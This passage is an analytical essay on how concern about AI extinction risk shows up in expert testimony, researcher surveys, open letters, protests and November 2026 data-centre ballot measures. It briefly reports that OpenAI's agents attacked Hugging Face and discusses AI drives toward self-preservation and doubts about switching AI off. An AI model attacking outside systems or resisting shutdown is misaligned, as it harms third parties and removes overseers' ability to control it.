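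That is a very large effect on specialists, who could read the whole paper and should have relied less than most people on knowing who wrote it. But Smith was also much older and better known than Inoua, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prize from that of the rest of his reputation. The reviewers were also judging work in Smith's own field, whereas Hinton's warnings concern what machines and companies will do in the future.

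No study appears to isolate what the prize adds to a warning about AI. The Existential Risk Observatory tested an article about Hinton more than a year before he won the prize, and compared it with articles that differed in both speaker and text. AI Impacts found that the argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven it tested, but that argument named no laureate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave AI experts passages by different authors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the text again varied with the author.

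A proper test would be simple. Researchers could show everyone the same clip of Hinton, with a caption that calls him either a computer scientist or a Nobel laureate. They would need many participants, because the difference is probably small. For an 80% chance of detecting it,

people in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share who are worried and d is the difference in that share between the groups. With p at one half and a difference of three percentage points, each group would need about 4,400 people. Participants who already knew about the prize would also have to be left out, or the caption would tell them nothing new.

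A laureate can also lose credibility by making political statements. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang tested how the journal Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden for president affected trust in it. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal less and requested fewer of its articles about COVID-19, while Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of it. Constantin reports that Hinton called President Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" in the Guardian interview of 13 October 2026. If Zhang's result applies to individual scientists, that remark may have lost Hinton Republican listeners and gained him few others. He made it after YouGov's September poll, so it can't explain why liberals and conservatives differed about extinction in that poll.

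### Public agreement and disagreement among experts

One eminent scientist is weaker evidence than a field that agrees, and researchers have studied messages about agreement much more thoroughly. The usual message says that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues tested versions of this message on about 1,100 Americans. People who saw it raised their estimate of how many scientists agree by about 13 percentage points more than a control group did. Van der Linden and colleagues call this estimate a "gateway" because they argue that people who think more scientists agree become more convinced, more worried and more willing to support action.

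Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments, most of them about climate change and genetically modified food, in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022). Consensus messages raised people's estimates of agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but their belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the middle of the public to about the 55th percentile of belief.

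Small changes in belief can still affect what people do. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 Czech doctors during the pandemic and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while most of the public thought only about half did. Learning the true figure raised vaccination by around four percentage points, and the difference lasted the nine months of the study (*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). The figure corrected a specific mistake, and a fact about what most doctors think may last longer than the fear an interview arouses.

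Campaigners can't simply copy this approach for AI, because researchers don't agree to anything like the same extent. An honest figure can even reduce fear. Suppose that people move part of the way from their own estimate to the expert's:

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × expert's estimate.

Suppose a listener's new estimate is a weighted average of her old one and an expert's, where w is the weight she gives the expert. A Nobel Prize might increase w. Hinton often puts the danger at 10% to 20%. If his estimate is taken as 15% and w is 0.3, a person who had thought the chance was 2% moves up to about 6%, while a person who started at 24%, the average in the AI Impacts experiment, moves down to about 21%. Giving Hinton more weight would lower the second person's estimate further. In practice she may respond more to his tone than to his number, but the effect of an expert's number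 depends on what listeners expected.

Visible disagreement among experts usually weakens public support for action. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported an experiment on 1,000 Americans in which even modest dissent among scientists lowered support. In a 2020 review of a broader set of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement between experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while admitting technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, usually did no harm. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk may therefore weaken his warning less than an opponent of equal standing who says he is wrong.

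### Reasons to believe Hinton

A viewer who can't follow an argument about neural networks has to judge the person making it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman says such a viewer can look at how well each expert answers objections, what credentials he has, whether he gains from being believed, how often he has been right, and whether other experts agree with him.

Hinton does well on several of these. He helped develop the methods behind current AI, so he knows how engineers train a network and how little they understand of the result. His most important prediction, that neural networks would work, also came true. He worked on them for decades while most of the field thought they would fail, and almost every well-known AI system now uses them. In a Swedish television interview that Nobel Prize Outreach lists, he explains why he is used to being the "only one in the room being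 right".

This record is impressive but partly a product of selection, because many scientists hold an unpopular belief for decades and the public hears mainly about those who turn out to be right. Hinton's success is good evidence of his judgement about neural networks, but weaker evidence that he is right when he holds an unpopular belief about something else.

In the documentary about him and Hassabis, he also tells the filmmakers that he feels a duty to speak, because his reputation has made him a spokesman and he has to stake all of it on this, iefimerida reports. A scientist who cares about his reputation has a reason not to raise a false alarm, but a forecast of 10% would hardly hurt it. If no disaster happens, he can point out that he gave that outcome a 90% chance. Critics would need many such forecasts to tell whether 10% was too high.

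### Reasons for doubt

The Nobel committee gave the prize for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. It did not assess Hinton's skill at forecasting or his views on extinction, which involve politics, competition between companies and the aims of machines that don't yet exist. Knowledge of neural networks is relevant to only some of this.

Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about jobs. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would read medical images better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in autumn 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had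 spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also uses this example. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he argues that AI made radiologists more efficient, so hospitals could treat more patients and needed more radiologists. On this account, Hinton confused one task, reading scans, with the whole job. He could be making a similar mistake in his warnings, since writing a persuasive message or breaking into a computer is only part of taking over the world. Still, a forecast about employment is weak evidence about whether people can control a machine more intelligent than they are.

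Research on forecasting supports some caution about famous experts. Philip Tetlock followed 284 people who gave professional opinions on politics and economics, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that those the media consulted most tended to forecast worse than less prominent ones. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues later ran a forecasting tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), that compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The typical AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the typical superforecaster 0.38%. Both are far below Hinton's figure. But the superforecasters' good records on other subjects did not make them good at forecasting AI. They gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,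 compared with 8.6% from the specialists, and AI did so that summer.

Credentials can't decide the matter either, because Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doesn't share their worry. LeCun led AI research at Meta for many years and told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models can't plan or understand the physical world well enough to become superintelligent, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Field describes LeCun's estimate of the risk as effectively zero, and that of Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, as 99%.

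### Huang's attack on the 10% to 20% figure

Huang had told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). He criticised Hinton by name on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show on 23 September 2026. Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reported the podcast remarks on 21 October, so a reader could easily mistake them for new criticism.

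When Klein raised Hinton's estimate, Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, also quotes him calling such predictions "hurtful" and saying that they could discourage young people from going to college. Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, which ignores the success of neural networks, the technology that Nvidia's chips mostly run. But Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang supported outside auditors and said that companies that can't control their AI models shouldn't release them, so he disagrees with Hinton less than the headlines suggest.

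Huang is right that the figure doesn't come from research, and Hinton had already said so. In August he told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess", as Scribner notes. He had used the same words in an earlier interview, saying that the chance of AI taking control was very likely above 1% and below 99%, according to Fortune. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a public conversation in which he called these numbers "all just gut feelings". He gave much the same answer when NDTV asked him about Huang (*Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*).

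What the figure refers to also varies, including in his exchange with Derbyshire on Newsnight, which NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes.

| Report | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | AI takes control | No date | 10–20% |
| Digital Watch | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Within 20 years | 20% |
| Scribner | Society collapses | No date | 10–20% |
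| NDTV Profit, on Newsnight | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| NDTV Profit, on Huang | Catastrophic harm | No date | 10–20% |
| Constantin | AI wipes out humanity | In the coming decades | 10–20% |

Some of the descriptions are the reporters' rather than Hinton's. Even so, a calculated probability should change with the event and the deadline. Society could collapse without everyone dying, so collapse should be more likely than extinction over the same period, and any disaster should be more likely in twenty years than in ten. A constant 10% risk in each decade would give

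chance within twenty years = 1 − 0.9² = 19%,

which fits the Digital Watch figure well. It doesn't fit the undated ones, which should be higher still unless the danger passes after a while.

Hinton replied to Huang in the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific, and made his comparison with a bus that might crash. The comparison explains why he doesn't need an exact figure, but it needs some figure. Nobody would refuse to board a bus with a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing. A simple rule makes the condition clear. Avoiding a danger is worthwhile when

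chance of disaster × harm it would do > benefit given up by avoiding it.

If the harm is the death of everyone, the expected harm is large whether the chance is 1% or 20%, so Hinton's argument for caution holds even if his estimate is far off. It fails if LeCun is right that the chance is effectively zero. Huang calls Hinton's figure unscientific, but that doesn't show that the chance is tiny, and his objection matters only if he can show that it is.

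Huang puts the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%, according to NDTV Profit. Hinton answered on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, Geo.tv reports. That objection applies to a confident zero at least as strongly as to 10%. The two men are also talking about different periods. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be one percentage point a year, or only about four points by the end of 2030. Most people who fear superintelligence would put even less of the risk in those early years, so the two men's estimates for 2030 may be only a few percentage points apart.

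Hinton also told NDTV that Huang has a large financial interest in fast progress because he wants to sell more chips. That is a reasonable basis for caution about Huang's assurances, though it doesn't make them false. Hinton has no comparable product to sell. His public role now depends on the warning, but that is a much smaller incentive than Nvidia's.

### What surveys of AI researchers find

Goldman's other test, whether experts agree, requires a survey. In the largest, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

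Hinton is therefore more worried than the typical researcher, but many others are similarly worried. LeCun is further from the middle of the field than he may seem on television, since at least half of the researchers gave 5% or more. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

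The survey also suggests that other researchers' numbers are no more calculated than Hinton's. AI Impacts asked some participants about extinction from AI for any reason and others about extinction because humans had failed to control it. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. The researchers answered in October 2023, long before the attack on Hugging Face, and only about 15% of those invited took part.

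Field's smaller survey helps explain the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that could develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. In Wallstreetcn's account, Huang takes almost exactly the first view when he says that AI is software with an objective and no will, and that engineers can make it safe by isolating and testing it. Hinton's doubts about the off switch fit the second view.

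The table shows how many respondents agreed with three of Field's statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
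| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both of the last two statements. They thought the danger was exaggerated but still wanted researchers to be concerned about it. A debate between Hinton and Huang would leave out this position.

Respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining power would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Field concludes that explaining such concepts should come first. But people who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety, so the causation could run the other way. Kestin and Soares found that the few self-described experts at the Harvard talk who changed their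 estimates lowered them.

The sample is also weak. Field found most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and they made up only about 9% of respondents, or at most ten people. Only 10% of those he emailed replied. If everyone who didn't reply had disagreed that researchers should be concerned, agreement among those he contacted would be 8%, and if they had all agreed, it would be 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but people with strong opinions about AI risk probably had more reason to answer.

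### Experts are more hopeful than the public

Experts are much more positive about AI in general than ordinary people are. The best-known comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found mainly through AI conferences.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
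|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found a similar gap using much more specific questions. They wrote 71 short scenarios, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", and asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of them. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging whether a development was good overall. The two groups nearly agreed about AI in medical diagnosis and its use by criminals, but differed over letting it decide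 court cases or make political decisions.

The public can't simply have adopted the typical expert's attitude to AI, because Pew would then have found far less concern. People may have listened to unusually worried experts such as Hinton, or formed their own opinion from news about jobs and fraud. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman that awareness of existential risk may come more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. That was plausible at the time because there had been few incidents to learn from.

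Experts also have interests and blind spots. Many of Pew's experts earn their living from AI, and people who expect a technology to do harm are less likely to make a career of it. Brauner and colleagues point to earlier research on nanotechnology, in which experts and the public differed in their values as well as their knowledge. A radiologist and an AI engineer could know the same facts about an AI system and disagree about whether its benefits justify its risks.

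### How the choice of guests distorts expert opinion

Most people never see these surveys and instead hear from the few experts whom producers invite. An interviewer who wants a large audience has reason to choose someone famous or alarming, and Hinton is both.

Suppose that a field has 100 researchers. Forty put the chance of extinction at 1%, forty at 5% and twenty at 30%, so the average is 8.4%. If producers are five times as likely to invite someone from the most worried group, the average guest's estimate is

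(40 × 1% + 40 × 5% + 100 × 30%) / 180 = 18%.

A regular viewer would think the field is more than twice as worried as it is, even if every guest were honest. The distortion can also go the other way. Producers of business programmes may prefer company heads like Huang, who are also famous but have reasons to be optimistic. If the worried group were only a fifth as likely as the others to appear, the average would be about 4.3%. And if Coxon is right that senior researchers hide their fear from the press, viewers may hear from the right people and still underestimate how worried they are.

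Inviting one guest from each side doesn't solve the problem. In the invented field, a debate between a researcher who said 1% and one who said 30% would suggest an even split, although twice as many researchers said 1% as said 30%. The forty who said 5% would not be represented.

Telling viewers the real numbers may not be enough to correct this. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told participants how many members of a panel of economists agreed with various claims, and showed some participants a comment from one economist on each side as well. Those who also read the comments were worse at telling the claims that nearly all the economists accepted from the ones that divided them.

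## Open letters, calls to legislators and votes

Experts can sign an open letter without waiting for a producer to invite them, and sometimes anyone else can sign it too. People can also write to their legislators, join a march or vote. These acts take more effort than watching a video, so they are usually stronger evidence of concern. Ruth, the invented viewer, is unlikely to call her representative about Hinton's interview.

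But the effort also keeps out many people who are worried:

number who act = number who get the chance × share whose concern outweighs the cost.

An open letter with 130,000 signatures could have reached 13 million people, of whom 1% signed, or 260,000 people, of whom half signed. The second group would be far more worried than the first, but the signature count would be the same.

In a 1993 paper, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann analyzed what a leader can learn from acts like these. In her model, people who take political action reveal something about what they know, but some activists would act regardless of what they knew, so a sensible leader discounts them. A legislator therefore learns much more from a hundred first-time protesters outside her office than from a hundred regular campaigners.

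### Four open letters about AI

Four letters have received much of the attention since 2023. The table shows how much they differ.

| Letter | What it asks for | Who could sign | Checks on signatures | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone | Email check, spam filter and staff review | 31,810 |
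| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | AI scientists and other notable figures | Email or personal contact | Over 300 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Anyone | Same as the pause letter on the main site | 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development | Employees of leading AI companies | Described in the press as "verified" | Over 1,300 |

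The Future of Life Institute organised both letters that anyone could sign. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate jobs, replace humans or take control of civilisation. Someone who cared only about jobs could honestly sign it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also gives a range of reasons, from lost freedoms to extinction.

Of the four, only the extinction statement names extinction and no other danger from AI. It is also the least suited to measuring public opinion, because the organisers wanted prominent signers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and states its aim as helping people voice concern about the most severe risks. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 names on the day the statement came out.

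A letter signed by experts is testimony. Its value depends on what the signers know and whether they are honest, and a thousand more names would add little to those of Hinton and Bengio. When a letter is open to everyone, the number of signers matters more than who they are, because it shows how many people were willing to sign. Even the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll, rather than the statement's signers, to show what the public thought. In that poll, 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future.

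Open letters are also easier to abuse. Someone shared the pause letter on social media before it was ready, and people maliciously added names to it. Yann LeCun was among those who denied having signed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it had since improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, though this assurance did not cover the rest of the list. It says it now requires email confirmation for every published signature, and calls a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the signer directly or found a public declaration.

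The number of signatures on the superintelligence statement has grown substantially. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 on 22 October 2025, the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000, and the statement's own site has shown 71,390. The 134,015 in the table comes from the institute's list of its letters. Some signatures came through Ekō, a campaign group that ran its own copy of the petition. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) had the impression that Ekō checked signatures less thoroughly. Ekō supplied 5,000 of the 71,390, so removing them would not change that total much.

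Even if all 134,015 signers were American adults, they would make up about 0.05% of the adult population. The other 99.95% don't necessarily disagree, since the petition offered no way to sign against it and most people probably never saw it. The signatures show that a ban has many committed supporters, but not whether 1% or 60% of the public supports it.

### What the employees' letter measures

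*Pacing the Frontier* is closer to a survey because its population is known. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That day, akrolsmir copied the list of signers in a piece also titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and counted 1,134, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total rose to 1,273 "verified" names, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324, according to Willison.

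*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed early, based on staff counts from LinkedIn. It gives 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The Google figure is probably too high, because it counts signers from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business, but divides them by a staff of about 10,000, when Google employs many times that number.

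Most employees therefore didn't sign, at least in the first days. Some must have disagreed with the letter, and others may not have heard about it or may have disliked signing things. Personal risk is a less obvious explanation than it would be for a letter that attacked an employer, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed this one and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, kept their names off the public list.

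The wording of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) probably did a lot to attract signers. The letter warns of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human control, but doesn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down now. thezvi, who supports the letter, praises these omissions because they let people sign without holding any particular view of how bad the danger is. Nate Soares complained that the letter played down the danger. Both reactions imply that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The count of 1,324 employees therefore partly reflects how little the letter asked of them, and doesn't show that they all fear extinction.

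Critics also questioned the signers' motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports the suspicion that large companies want rules that would keep out smaller rivals. It also quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who said of the bosses among the signers, "They could just stop." The letter's answer is that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. That is reasonable, but it also allows signers to carry on as before.

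Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger are both on the list. Both had testified in July, and they testified again, in much stronger terms, in the remarks that set off the September news stories.

### Messages, marches, a book and a film

A message to a legislator takes more effort than a signature and goes to someone who can act on it. One of the few published counts is for a Siliconversations video that led to more than 2,000 emails, according to people involved in the campaign. If the senders had been spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, each member would have received about five emails. That is very few for a district of roughly 760,000 people, though an office that has never received a letter about superintelligence might notice them.

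Protests against AI have been small. Business Insider reported about 60 people at a demonstration by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. MIT Technology Review estimated that a few hundred people marched through the same part of London in February 2026. Their complaints ranged from low-quality AI content to human extinction. Both estimates came from journalists, who have less reason than organisers to overstate attendance. However, marches are a poor measure of how common a worry is, because most people never march, even about the issues they tell pollsters matter most.

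Attention to AI risk can also cost money, as when people buy a book about it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list in September 2025. The list ranks books against others bought that week and doesn't give the number of copies sold. Soares had asked supporters to order the book in advance, because advance orders count towards the first week's sales. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well an existing community organised itself. Some buyers were presumably critics and reviewers, and some copies remain unread.

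*The AI Doc*, a documentary in which the director Daniel Roher questions both worried researchers and the heads of AI companies, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. For a film, the usual figure is box office takings, which studios supply and which has to be converted:

tickets sold = takings / average ticket price.

If, hypothetically, the film took $1 million at $12 a ticket, about 83,000 people would have bought tickets. That is less than 1% of the 12 million views reported for Hinton's podcast interview. Each ticket would be better evidence of interest than a view, because the buyer gave up an evening and some money. Ticket sales would still not be good evidence of fear, because the film gives optimists plenty of time and some people would have gone to hear them.

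### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Elections avoid some of these problems because they attract many more people than petitions do and count opponents as well as supporters. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a proposed review of certain large developments.

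Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans (three of them in Ohio) and twelve partial bans. In the other 13 contests that the industry lost, voters presumably rejected something that would have helped a data centre. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's slightly different total of 44 restrictions.

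Some reports made the results sound more sweeping than they were. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says in its headline that ten states "all voted to ban them", although no state held a statewide vote and one of the ten was North Dakota. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, points out that many measures apply only to data centers above a certain size or only for a limited period, such as 180 days.

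Even so, the margins were large. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data-centre development. It also repeats an estimate by Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if that is exaggerated, campaign spending doesn't seem to explain the results.

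Voters' motives are harder to establish, but most of the evidence points to local concerns. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity bills, land use and local control. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. In Ohio, 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University attributed this to worries about household bills and the electricity grid, according to FOX 2 Detroit. These explanations agree with Quinnipiac's poll, though it didn't include AI danger among the reasons opponents could choose.

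The measures were also about local effects. The most common kind, according to the National Law Review, capped a data centre's demand for electricity, typically at 25 megawatts. One in Kansas banned facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Neither rule depends on what the computers do. A company could still train a dangerous AI system in a data centre that recycles its water, and a ban would also stop a data centre that only stores photographs.

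Local votes against data centres are weaker evidence about motives than they look, because a town can regulate land, water and noise but not how a company trains AI. A voter terrified of superintelligence would have marked the measure the same way as a neighbour angry about his electricity bill. There are probably some such voters, but moving a data centre to the next county does little for someone whose main fear is extinction and a great deal for someone who dislikes the noise.

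In a national poll after the election, more than half of midterm voters said that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote, Mother Jones reports. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many meant AI itself. It also prompted voters by naming both, and AI was not among the top three priorities in Gallup's poll before the election. An exit poll asking voters in the 41 places to explain their choice in their own words would be much more useful.

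The places weren't typical either. Residents rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, so many of these towns already had an active campaign. But national polls find majorities against local data centres, so votes elsewhere would probably go the same way.

### How politicians judge what the public wants

Politicians see the same letters, crowds and election results, and often misread them. In a 2018 paper, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys in which 3,765 American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates for state legislatures, estimated what share of their constituents supported various policies on subjects such as guns, abortion and health care. They compared these estimates with actual opinion in each district and found that politicians of both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, with Republicans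 overestimating the most.

They suggest that the mistake comes partly from who gets in touch. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones. A politician who judged opinion by her mail would therefore have thought her district more conservative than it was, even if she read every letter carefully. The surveys are from 2012 and 2014, so the pattern of who contacts legislators may have changed since.

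Later studies suggest that politicians outside America make the same error and that it is hard to correct. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found the same conservative bias in most of them. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators free access to data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at the data, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards. But Daniel Butler and David Nickerson found that New Mexico legislators who received survey results from their own districts before a vote on a spending proposal were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The results may differ because Butler and Nickerson sent one relevant number when the legislators needed it.

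None of these studies asked about AI, where a legislator could underestimate public concern, overestimate it, or do both on different questions. A legislator who hears mainly from technology companies may not realise that about three quarters of Americans want more regulation. One whose letters come mainly from people who have watched videos about superintelligence may greatly overestimate how many of her constituents rank extinction among their chief worries.

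A few letters from people who care can change a legislator's vote, whether or not those people are representative of the public. In a Michigan experiment that Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported in 2015, citizens telephoned randomly chosen state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Legislators may be less flexible about AI, where the companies affected lobby hard.

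Attention can also matter to politicians because of what the public might think later. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators worry about the opinions that inattentive voters could form if an opponent raised an issue during a campaign. To such a legislator, a large audience for Hinton suggests that an opponent could easily interest voters in AI risk, even if most viewers have forgotten him. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won by about five points, but nobody knows how many votes the advertisements gained him.

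Experts also warn politicians directly. Hinton briefed members of Congress in September 2026. They were a much smaller audience than he usually reaches, but any of them can introduce a bill. He was there as a witness, and members could find him convincing without believing that any of their constituents agreed with him.

Politicians who cite the warnings often want more than the people who gave them. New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer mentioned the letter's 1,300 signers while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signers had asked for tools and an international effort, not mandatory rules. Congressman Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, linked the July letter to a proposed law requiring a kill switch for AI, according to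 The Next Web. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on companies to agree immediately on how to pace their work, while the July letter had asked only for the means to do so later.

The data-centre votes could affect AI in a similar way. The National Law Review expects the new limits to make adding computing capacity slower and harder. If enough towns adopt similar limits, people who voted over their electricity bills will have slowed AI development somewhat, as many of the scientists want. Further votes are due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December.
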